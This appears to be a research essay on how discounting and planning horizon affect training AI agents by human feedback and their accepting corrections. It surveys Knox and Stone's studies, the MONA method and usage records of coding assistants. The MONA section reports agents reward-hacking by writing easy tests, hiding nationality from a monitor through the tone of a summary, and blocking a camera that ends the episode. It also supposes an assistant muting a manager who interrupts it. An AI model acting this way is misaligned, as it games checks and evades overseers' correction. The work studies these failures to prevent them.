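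Such a person can still be consistent over time. In one version of the discounting that Ko and Huh use for this case, the weight of a reward t steps away is 1/(1+t) at the start, the same as hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. But after one step without a loss, the person has learned that the risk is probably low, and the weight of the next step rises from 1/2 to 2/3. These weights satisfy the consistency condition, so the person never abandons a plan just because time has passed. For example, a manager who doubts that the sales project will survive the quarter may look impatient on any one day but still keep the appointments she has planned.

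Economists have shown that poor forecasting can also produce a hyperbolic curve, even for a perfectly patient person. Suppose the benefit of a review is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The manager's forecast of a benefit t days away has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a variance of kt. The manager's best estimate of the benefit is then the forecast divided by 1 + kt. With k = 0.1, a benefit ten days away counts for half its value on average. The manager is making sensible use of an unreliable forecast and has no bias towards the present.

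Some evidence suggests that mistakes play a part. The smokers who keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow are wrong about themselves each time. Evans and colleagues' participants often thought a false belief was the most likely explanation for behaviour that temptation could also explain. Neither observation shows how much of people's hyperbolic discounting comes from error.

If the manager skips the review because they give too much weight to today's effort, a commitment made on Monday protects them, and the assistant should hold them to it. If the cause is a poor forecast, Tuesday's decision is probably better because it uses newer information, and a commitment could bind the manager to Monday's mistake. The assistant would do more good by showing the manager which figures will be wrong and who will read them. The manager's response might also help the assistant identify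 the cause. A manager who had only failed to see the benefit would then do the review, while one who agrees that it matters but still puts it off until tomorrow is more likely to need an appointment they can't cancel on the day.

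## Experiments that vary how far ahead a trained agent looks

Much of the evidence on impatience comes from simulated people, who, unlike real people, don't change tactics when an agent ignores them. Between 2012 and 2015, the computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had real people train agents by reward and punishment, and varied the agents' discount factor, γ. The agents were far simpler than today's language models, but each used γ directly to choose its actions, so Knox and Stone could set its patience exactly.

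### Training by reward and punishment

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone were the first to point out that researchers had mostly set the discount factor, γ, between 0 and 0.9 when a person supplied the rewards, although they seldom set it below 0.9 when a program does. One project with human rewards used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

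*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports six experiments that tested whether short-sighted agents learn better from people. Four were user studies, with 267 participants in total after exclusions. The other two reused rewards that 19 people had given an agent in mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

In the user studies, a cartoon robot moved through a grid of 30 squares towards a goal 19 moves away. It took a step about every 0.8 seconds, and participants pressed one key to reward it (+1) or another to punish it (−1). They were asked to teach it to reach the goal as fast as possible, but they decided when to reward it. The robot learned to predict the reward a person would give for each move in each square, then chose the moves with the highest discounted total of predicted rewards. The basic version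 recalculated the whole plan about 40 times per step, so its plan was almost perfect for whichever discount factor γ it used.

The first user study used an episodic task, in which each attempt ended at the goal and the robot ignored any reward from later attempts. Training stopped after five successes or 300 steps. Knox and Stone published the success rates only as a chart, but their significance tests match the following numbers of people who got the robot to the goal all five times.

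| Discount factor | Fully successful trainers |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 10 of 10 |
| γ = 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| γ = 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
| γ = 1 | 1 of 7 |

The result was even clearer in the mountain-car analysis, where Knox and Stone applied 15 discount factors to the same 19 sets of rewards, so only the discount factor varied. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 sets led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 1 all of them did. However, the people who gave these rewards had trained an agent with γ = 0, and they might have rewarded an agent with a higher discount factor differently. The grid study avoids this problem because each participant trained a robot that already had the discount factor under test.

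### Positive circuits

Patient agents failed because people tend to reward more than they punish. In an earlier study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone found the same in 45 of 46 trainers from their earlier work. Eight of those trainers were teaching Tetris to agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

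If a loop of moves earns more reward than punishment, an agent that looks far ahead can repeat it forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the rewards. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. Suppose a person gives the robot a reward of 1 for each of the 19 moves to the goal, and a loop along the way earns an average of 0.5 per move. The table shows what each plan is worth to the robot at the start.

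| Discount factor | Go to the goal and stop | Circle forever | Go to the goal, restart and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 8.6 | 5 | 10 |
| γ = 0.99 | 17 | 50 | 100 |

If the task ends at the goal, the robot prefers to circle when γ is above about 0.96. At γ = 1, the loop has infinite value, so no finite reward at the goal could outweigh it.

The rewards participants gave fit this explanation. In the first grid study, 35 of the 42 participants created at least one positive circuit. In mountain car, the agents collected more predicted reward as their driving got worse. Participants also adapted to the robot they had. Everyone with a γ = 0 robot gave more reward than punishment, but most people with a γ = 0.99 or γ = 1 robot did the opposite. One man with a γ = 0.9 robot reported that it responded only to the punishment key. Punishment can work because reaching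 the goal ends it, but half of the people who mostly punished still created a positive circuit.

A manager who praised every sign of progress on the sales report could create the same problem. A patient assistant that learned only from this praise would have a reason to keep revising the report and never deliver it. More praise would lengthen the delay, so the manager would have to learn to withhold it.

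### Tasks that restart

Knox and Stone addressed this by making the task continuing. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and it now counted the rewards from every later attempt. The last column of the table shows why this helps. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of all plans equally, so a person's generosity with rewards doesn't change which plan is best.

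Knox and Stone repeated the grid study with an endless version of the task and 107 participants. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 people were fully successful, compared with 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. They expected the poor result at γ = 1 because an endless task has no finite total reward to maximize without discounting. Differences between the discount factors below 1 were not significant. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) describes this as the first success in training a far-sighted agent by human reward.

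Far-sighted robots also tended to cope better than short-sighted ones when conditions changed. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained robots from each of ten squares off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. The researchers then blocked the best route near the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values.

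The short-sighted robots learned which move to make in each square, while many of the far-sighted ones learned roughly where the goal was. A person would have had to correct a short-sighted robot again after the route changed. The comparison is imperfect because robots with different discount factors may have visited different squares during training.

### Limits of restarting

The success at γ = 0.99 depended on a planner that could consider every square. In larger problems, an agent has to concentrate on the states it can soon reach. Knox and Stone tested a planner that does this by simulating 40-step paths from the robot's current position. With this planner, the median time to first reach the goal in the continuing task rose from 70 steps to 250.

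They suspect that human generosity caused this problem too. The robot initially valued every square at zero. Praise then raised the value of squares it had already visited, so it stayed near them. If it never moved toward the goal, the person couldn't reward it for doing so.

In their last study, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal. Trainers could no longer succeed by punishing everything, because the robot would go to the pit to end the punishment sooner. The full planner did best when the task restarted, but when the task ended at the goal or the pit, the robot with the weaker planner was significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than the one with the full planner. Knox and Stone attribute this to the weaker planner being less likely to find the positive circuits. Better planning can therefore make an agent harder to train if the agent is adding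 up the wrong rewards.

Their advice at the time was to use short-sighted learning in applications and to continue research on far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

### Reversing an earlier lesson

Teaching sometimes requires a person to reverse an earlier lesson, and an agent that looks further ahead can be slower to learn the change. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2021), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues asked 305 people to train a cartoon dog on a row of four tiles. The dog started on the tile next to its home, and they had to teach it to walk home from every tile. A good teacher therefore had to lead the dog away from home first and then teach it to turn around.

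Participants gave feedback between −1 and 1 after each move and could see the dog's current preferences. Each person trained three dogs of the same type, for up to 40 steps per dog. The researchers proved that an ideal teacher would need 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's discount factor, so any difference in success would come from the participants.

| Discount factor | Successful training sessions |
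|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 56% |
| γ = 0.1 | 51% |
| γ = 0.45 | 42% |
| γ = 0.9 | 28% |

Only the dogs with γ = 0 and γ = 0.1 differed significantly from those with γ = 0.9. Successful sessions took 17 to 19 steps at every discount factor, so the study abstract's claim that teaching is more efficient at lower discount factors is true only of the success rate.

The dogs' learning rule suggests why reversing a lesson was harder at γ = 0.9. After each move, the dog kept a tenth of the move's old value and added nine-tenths of a new estimate, which was the feedback plus γ times the value of the best move from the next tile. Suppose moving left has a value of 0.9, the next tile's best move also has a value of 0.9, and the teacher gives −0.5 to discourage going left. The new value is

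γ = 0: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.36

γ = 0.9: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = +0.37

The short-sighted dog now dislikes going left, but the patient dog still likes it because of earlier praise on the next tile. A correction of −1 would have worked on both. People therefore need to correct the patient dog more strongly or repeatedly, and they may not realize this if they think of feedback as a comment on the last move.

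Another type of short-sighted dog also treated feedback as a comment, using each piece as evidence about which move was right, but it learned successfully in only 35% of sessions. Chuang and colleagues point out that this dog becomes hard to persuade once it is confident about a move, which is a disadvantage when the teacher wants to reverse a lesson.

### Whether feedback already includes the future

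A short-sighted learner would not need foresight if people's feedback already reflected their judgement of what will happen later. For instance, a manager who approves a table may mean that it is a good basis for the finished report. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research to support this view. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that human feedback often contains foresight, and Knox and others (2024) modelled such feedback as an advantage, which measures how good an action is in the long run compared with the alternatives.

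Suppose the manager scores the best action in each situation at 0 and gives every other action a negative score equal to its long-run loss. A learner with γ = 0 then acts well over the whole job by choosing the action with the highest score at each step. A patient learner does just as well, because no plan can total more than 0 and only plans made up entirely of best actions total 0.

The short-sighted and patient learners differ once the manager adds a point of praise to every score. The short-sighted learner still picks the right action, because the ranking of actions in each situation hasn't changed. The patient learner may prefer to keep a job going rather than finish it. People's tendency to score generously is therefore a better argument for short-sighted learning than foresight alone.

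In Knox and Stone's blocked-route experiment, the person's feedback reflected a forecast about one route, so it no longer helped a short-sighted learner once that route closed. A learner that had worked out the goal could make a new plan without waiting for more feedback.

### How MONA changes the training signal

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that need several steps, because a person may see nothing wrong with any single step.

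Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by everything that follows:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA judges it only by the immediate reward and an approval score:

rₜ + aₜ

Here aₜ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the agent does next or how the job turns out. An early step therefore gains nothing from a later reward unless the overseer expected that step to be useful.

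Good forecasts can fully replace the agent's own foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if approval equals the reward the best policy would go on to earn. If approval instead equals the reward some expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

With MONA, the overseer's patience matters instead of the assistant's. In the earlier choice between tables, an overseer with δ = 0.9 would train the assistant to build the calendar table, and one with δ = 0.99 would train it to keep the monthly figures. Hudson's transformation also uses a forecast as the immediate reward, but it assumes that the agent will refuse every correction. A MONA overseer can approve a step because it makes a later correction easier.

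### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the main comparisons.

In the programming environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests the code passed, and this score had ten times the weight of the tests' score. Suppose an easy set of tests and a thorough set are both correct, and the code passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. With ordinary training, the total reward is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the easy set and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the thorough set. With MONA, the reward for the test-writing step is 0.1 in both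 cases, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easy.

In the loan environment, the same model summarized an application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. An agent could therefore get more than 70% right only by hiding the nationality from the monitor.

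The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can put two boxes in the hole.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
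|---|---|---|
| Programming | Wrote easy tests, scored higher on them and did worse on hidden tests | Scored lower on its own tests and did better on hidden tests |
| Loans | Exceeded 70% by hiding nationality in the summary | Reached about 70% without using nationality |
| Camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

The results held across ten training runs per method for programming and five for loans. In the loan task, both methods reduced the monitor's penalty to less than 0.002 out of 1, so the penalty did not reveal that one agent was cheating. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same. In one example, the ordinary agent described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

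A weakness of the programming result is that Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer. Gemini was already good at these problems, and they wanted to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that the instruction affected what it explored and learned.

The camera experiment is the closest of the three to a test of correction, because the camera acts as an automatic order to stop. Blocking it takes extra steps, but episodes last at most 50 steps, so the delay can reduce the reward by at most 0.5, while the second box adds 1. An agent that looks far enough ahead to count the second box therefore has a reason to block the camera. A neural network trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to do so in two of three ordinary runs.

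### When the overseer can't foresee which steps are good

The camera experiment also tested how accurate approval needs to be. Farquhar and colleagues started with perfect forecasts for an agent that pushes in one box, then added random errors. They also varied how many steps the agent optimized over, from one, as in MONA, to the whole episode.

With accurate approval, the agent did the task well with a horizon of one step. As errors in the approval grew, it needed a longer horizon, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. In practice, a designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating that number conservatively.

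A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In a small example from the same paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91.

A more basic drawback of MONA is that the agent may not learn good steps that look bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained on experts' approval would probably not learn to play it. The sales assistant could likewise miss a better way of organizing the figures because no manager would see its purpose in advance.

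### Approval that depends on outcomes

Reward hacking returned in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve approval by basing it on outcomes, even though the agent still optimized only one step. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result determined the agent's approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to it.

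The paper ranks six ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves and approves only steps that would help them. According to the paper, it will probably often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step is if the agent carries on, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer watches the real job to the end and passes its reward back to every step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

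It is still an open question how much outcomes can influence approval before MONA's protection fails. To address this question, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces the public camera environment and extends it to learned approval, in which a trained model replaces the overseer. A learned overseer would be useful for long jobs, since no person could rate every step. But if its training data showed how earlier jobs turned out, outcomes could influence approval indirectly.

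MONA's rule against using outcomes also blocks the most direct way for an assistant to learn from a late correction. Suppose the manager approves the first table, finds the mistake ten steps later and wants training to discourage that table. Lowering the table's approval score then would make approval depend on the outcome. The manager can still approve or reject the next step, and can use the experience to make better forecasts on the next report.

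Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people should rate an assistant's answer with hindsight, after seeing a simulated outcome, so that they don't reward flattery that will later harm them. Farquhar and colleagues respond that flattery is a single-step hack, which other methods can address, and that hindsight encourages hacks that take many steps. Whether to use hindsight depends on whether an overseer is more likely to miss a bad answer or a bad plan.

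MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also earn reward by misleading the overseer about its current action. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

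### An assistant that plans ahead and stays uncertain

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, AssistanceZero, takes almost the opposite approach. It plans ahead itself, and its uncertainty about the goal keeps it responsive to the person. Given what the person has done so far, a neural network predicts their next actions and the reward for each possible move, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan. A correction changes the predictions and therefore the whole plan. This is how the assistant could remove all the excess wall blocks after the person broke one.

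The assistant trained with a search outperformed both the imitation-trained assistant and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search, and participants needed fewer actions to finish a house with its help. An assistant trained to plan over a long task can therefore accept a correction and extend it to cases the person didn't mention. A MONA-trained assistant would extend a correction this way only if an overseer had approved of similar steps.

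These comparisons changed the whole training method, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from looking further ahead. Switching off the search after training changed only the lookahead and made almost no difference. The corrections were also immediate and easy to see, unlike a message about fiscal quarters that arrives ten steps late.

### Training objectives and acquired goals

The robots in Knox and Stone's studies and the dogs in Chuang and colleagues' study used γ in their calculations, so changing γ changed how far ahead they looked. MONA changes only the objective that training optimizes, and the trained neural network may have learned to pursue results much more than one step away. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that language models can write coherent paragraphs after learning to predict one word at a time.

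An accident in the loan experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can differ from what its reward encourages. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality openly increased the reward. The agent with ordinary training still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone.

Some evidence also suggests that a short-sighted objective can change long-range behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues started one small network with a policy that always blocked the camera, then trained it with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box. But it had practised blocking the camera in that same environment, so the training could act on the habit directly.

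A language model might acquire a long-range goal in earlier training and have no chance to act on it during MONA training. For example, a sales assistant that had come to value finishing reports could earn approval for thousands of sensible steps. If no manager ever interrupted it in training, no one could tell from its approval scores whether it would mute a manager who did.

A more direct experiment would train matched models with short and long horizons, then give both an unfamiliar task in which blocking a correction takes some effort now and brings a benefit only later. By varying the delay before the benefit, researchers could estimate how far ahead each model's own goals extend. Farquhar and colleagues instead evaluated their agents on the same kinds of task they had used for training.

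## What usage records and tests of current models show

Evidence about today's assistants comes from records of how people supervise them and from questionnaires in which the models choose between sooner and later rewards. Nobody can set a deployed language model's discount factor, γ, and watch people train it, as Knox and Stone could with an agent. Most of the records cover programming assistants, which read files, edit code and run commands for a person.

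### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data on the company's Claude models. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program) by agents that customers had built. Anthropic could see these calls only in isolation. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming assistant, where the company could follow whole sessions. It analysed samples of 500,000 sessions, 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

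A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over the study, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. It then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

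### When people step in

By default, Claude Code users had to approve each action, but they could switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

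Step-by-step review takes effort at every action and rarely changes anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 3% of requests to approve an action but 39% of Claude's plans. If a review is useful only when it leads to a rejection, each rejection must be worth at least about 33 times the effort of checking one action, but only about 2.6 times the effort of checking one plan. Correcting a plan can also improve every later step. Experienced users may therefore be saving their effort for moments when more is at stake.

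The data don't establish this, partly because Anthropic didn't measure the stakes of each interruption. It did group the reasons for stopping, and the most common ones were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
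| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions were clearly meant to correct Claude, and some of the rest look more like impatience. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. New users can also reject an action when Claude asks for approval, so counting only their interruptions understates how often they correct it.

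Giving up step-by-step review may reduce protection less than it seems to. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic published the result to support a product change. From August 14, 2026, an automated check replaced most approval requests by default on its main individual and team plans, so auto-approval rates after that date are weaker evidence of what users would choose.

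Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Choosing which quarters a sales report should use is a planning decision, the kind people usually make themselves.

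Claude also took more actions per message for experts in the subject, about 12 compared with about five for novices. If both waited until the end of the turn to correct Claude's first action, the expert's correction would come later. For an assistant with γ = 0.9, a benefit five actions away keeps 59% of its value and one 12 actions away keeps 28%.

Experts were better at rescuing sessions that had run into trouble. Anthropic could verify success, for example from passing tests, in 15% of experts' troubled sessions and 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Like Sharma and colleagues' interviews, the session records can't show whether people who abandoned a session found the problem too hard to explain or doubted that explaining would help.

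### Whether the assistant asks first

Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This would help an impatient user, since answering a question usually takes less effort than finding a mistake.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found fewer questions. It covers almost 18,000 sessions with several programming assistants, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%, depending on how much of the code the assistant wrote. Claude may ask more often on hard tasks, which these averages would not show, and the two teams may have counted different things as questions.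 Developers who share their logs may also differ from other users. It is still unclear whether the assistant or the person usually stops the work first.

### Corrections after the work is done

Most corrections in the SWE-chat data came after the assistant had stopped. Users objected to its output after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so the delay was usually short.

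The delay is longer when an assistant finishes a whole draft before anyone looks at it. GitHub Copilot can submit a pull request, a set of changes that developers review before adding them to a project. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests and found that people intervened in 42% of them, typically for two rounds. After the first intervention, Copilot's next round of work was 20.8 steps and 8.4 minutes shorter, because many requests were small and specific. Late corrections can therefore be easy to carry out if the work is still a proposal. However, people might not have bothered to correct larger mistakes, and in some cases developers had to guide Copilot through several versions of the same pull request.

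Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined how much harm mistakes had done by the time someone objected. They found 16,118 objections in 20,574 sessions, over a quarter of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In 90.5% of cases, the developer had lost only effort and trust. Eleven cases, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. When the log showed how a problem ended, the assistant had fixed it after an objection 91% of the time and without one 3% of the time. This is weak evidence about how often assistants correct themselves, because Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected to it.

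Claude judged 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A late correction can't undo these. If they were spread evenly, a job of forty actions would have about a 27% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most jobs may have none while a few have many. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily mistakes.

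### What the records leave out

Nobody can count the corrections that people decided not to give. A developer may fix a small error without mentioning it, and an error that the developer never notices leaves no trace. Baumann and colleagues found some evidence of unreported fixes by comparing the code that assistants wrote with the code that developers saved to their projects. Only 59% of the assistants' code survived, mainly because developers left code out. Some of those omissions were corrections that the assistant never received. Likewise, the 58% of Copilot's pull requests without human intervention may include good work, work that nobody read closely and work that developers ignored.

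Users also choose their own tasks. If they delegate only what they can easily check, corrections will seem easy and lasting damage rare. People can run software to see whether it works, but a manager would find it harder to test whether a sales report uses the right quarters. People who find corrections too much trouble may also stop using the product, so the group of experienced users would not include them.

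As people supervise more agents at once, they have less attention for each, so fewer corrections may be worth the effort. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's assistant for programming and office work. During a week in June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI ran only one agent at a time, but 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more at once at some point.

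### Turn length, task length and planning horizon

A long turn doesn't mean that an assistant is planning far ahead. One assistant could spend 45 minutes converting files one at a time without considering anything beyond the current file, while another could spend ten seconds saving the monthly sales figures because the manager might need them next quarter. Turn length also depends on speed. If a model produced output 2.5 times faster, a 45-minute turn could shrink to 18 minutes with the same plan.

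Task length is a different measure, based on human working time. Anthropic notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take people nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns was about 42 minutes. It warns against comparing the two directly. Baumann and colleagues' later data also show a gap, with a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes when METR's estimate had reached 12 hours.

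OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users had asked Codex for at least one task that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on one day in June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, which is possible only because several agents ran in parallel. None of these figures measures how much a consequence fifty steps away affects what an assistant does now.

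### Whether language models have a discount rate

Researchers have tried to measure this more directly by giving language models the same choices economists give people. If a model has a discount rate, that one rate should predict its answers across different amounts, delays and wordings.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 12 models were given a list of eight choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model named the question at which it would first switch to the later payment, and its answer implied a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. The instructions "be future-oriented" and "be present-oriented" moved DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini across most of this range. Both were also patient when told to act as a finance minister and impatient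 when told to imagine a national disaster.

The other models' answers were harder to interpret. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, a small Llama model's answers were scattered, and GPT-4o tended to discount more when told to think of the future. These models are now old, but some newer models have also answered inconsistently. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between money today and a larger sum later. A consistent discounter would choose the later sum more often as the premium grew and less often as the delay grew. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern.

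Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to models' answers on a standard questionnaire. The models' discount rates, k, were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. With delays in days, a reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is about 77 days for people and more than 200 for the models. But the rates weren't stable, because step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

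A second test asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, when the money would be useful only if it arrived before a deadline of one to five years. The main model, a small version of Qwen3, chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended on the order of the options, and the size of the later reward made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time. Their choices don't show that they are patient, because an agent with any discount factor should reject money that comes too late to use.

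### Why a stated choice is weak evidence

A model that answers these questions receives no money and doesn't have to wait. Its answers may reflect what people in its training data tend to say, or the role its instructions give it. An assistant that sounds patient when told to play a finance minister might sound impatient when a company tells it to work quickly.

The timescales are also very different. At k = 0.005 per day, a reward 45 minutes away loses less than 0.02% of its value. An assistant that discounted at that rate would hardly discount anything within a single turn, so it would have good reason to prepare for a correction ten steps later. If it deletes the monthly figures anyway, it may not have foreseen the correction, which is a problem of planning depth, or it may have learned in training to finish quickly. The questionnaire can't show which explanation is correct.

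Rios-Sialer and colleagues could tell short-term from long-term content in Qwen3's internal activity with 99% accuracy, even though the model handled deadlines badly. Adding a signal to that activity multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adjusting γ in a language model, but it changed only what the model wrote. Like myopic training, it leaves open what the model would pursue over a long job. The researchers list multi-step tasks as future work, and none of their questions involved anyone who might correct the model later.
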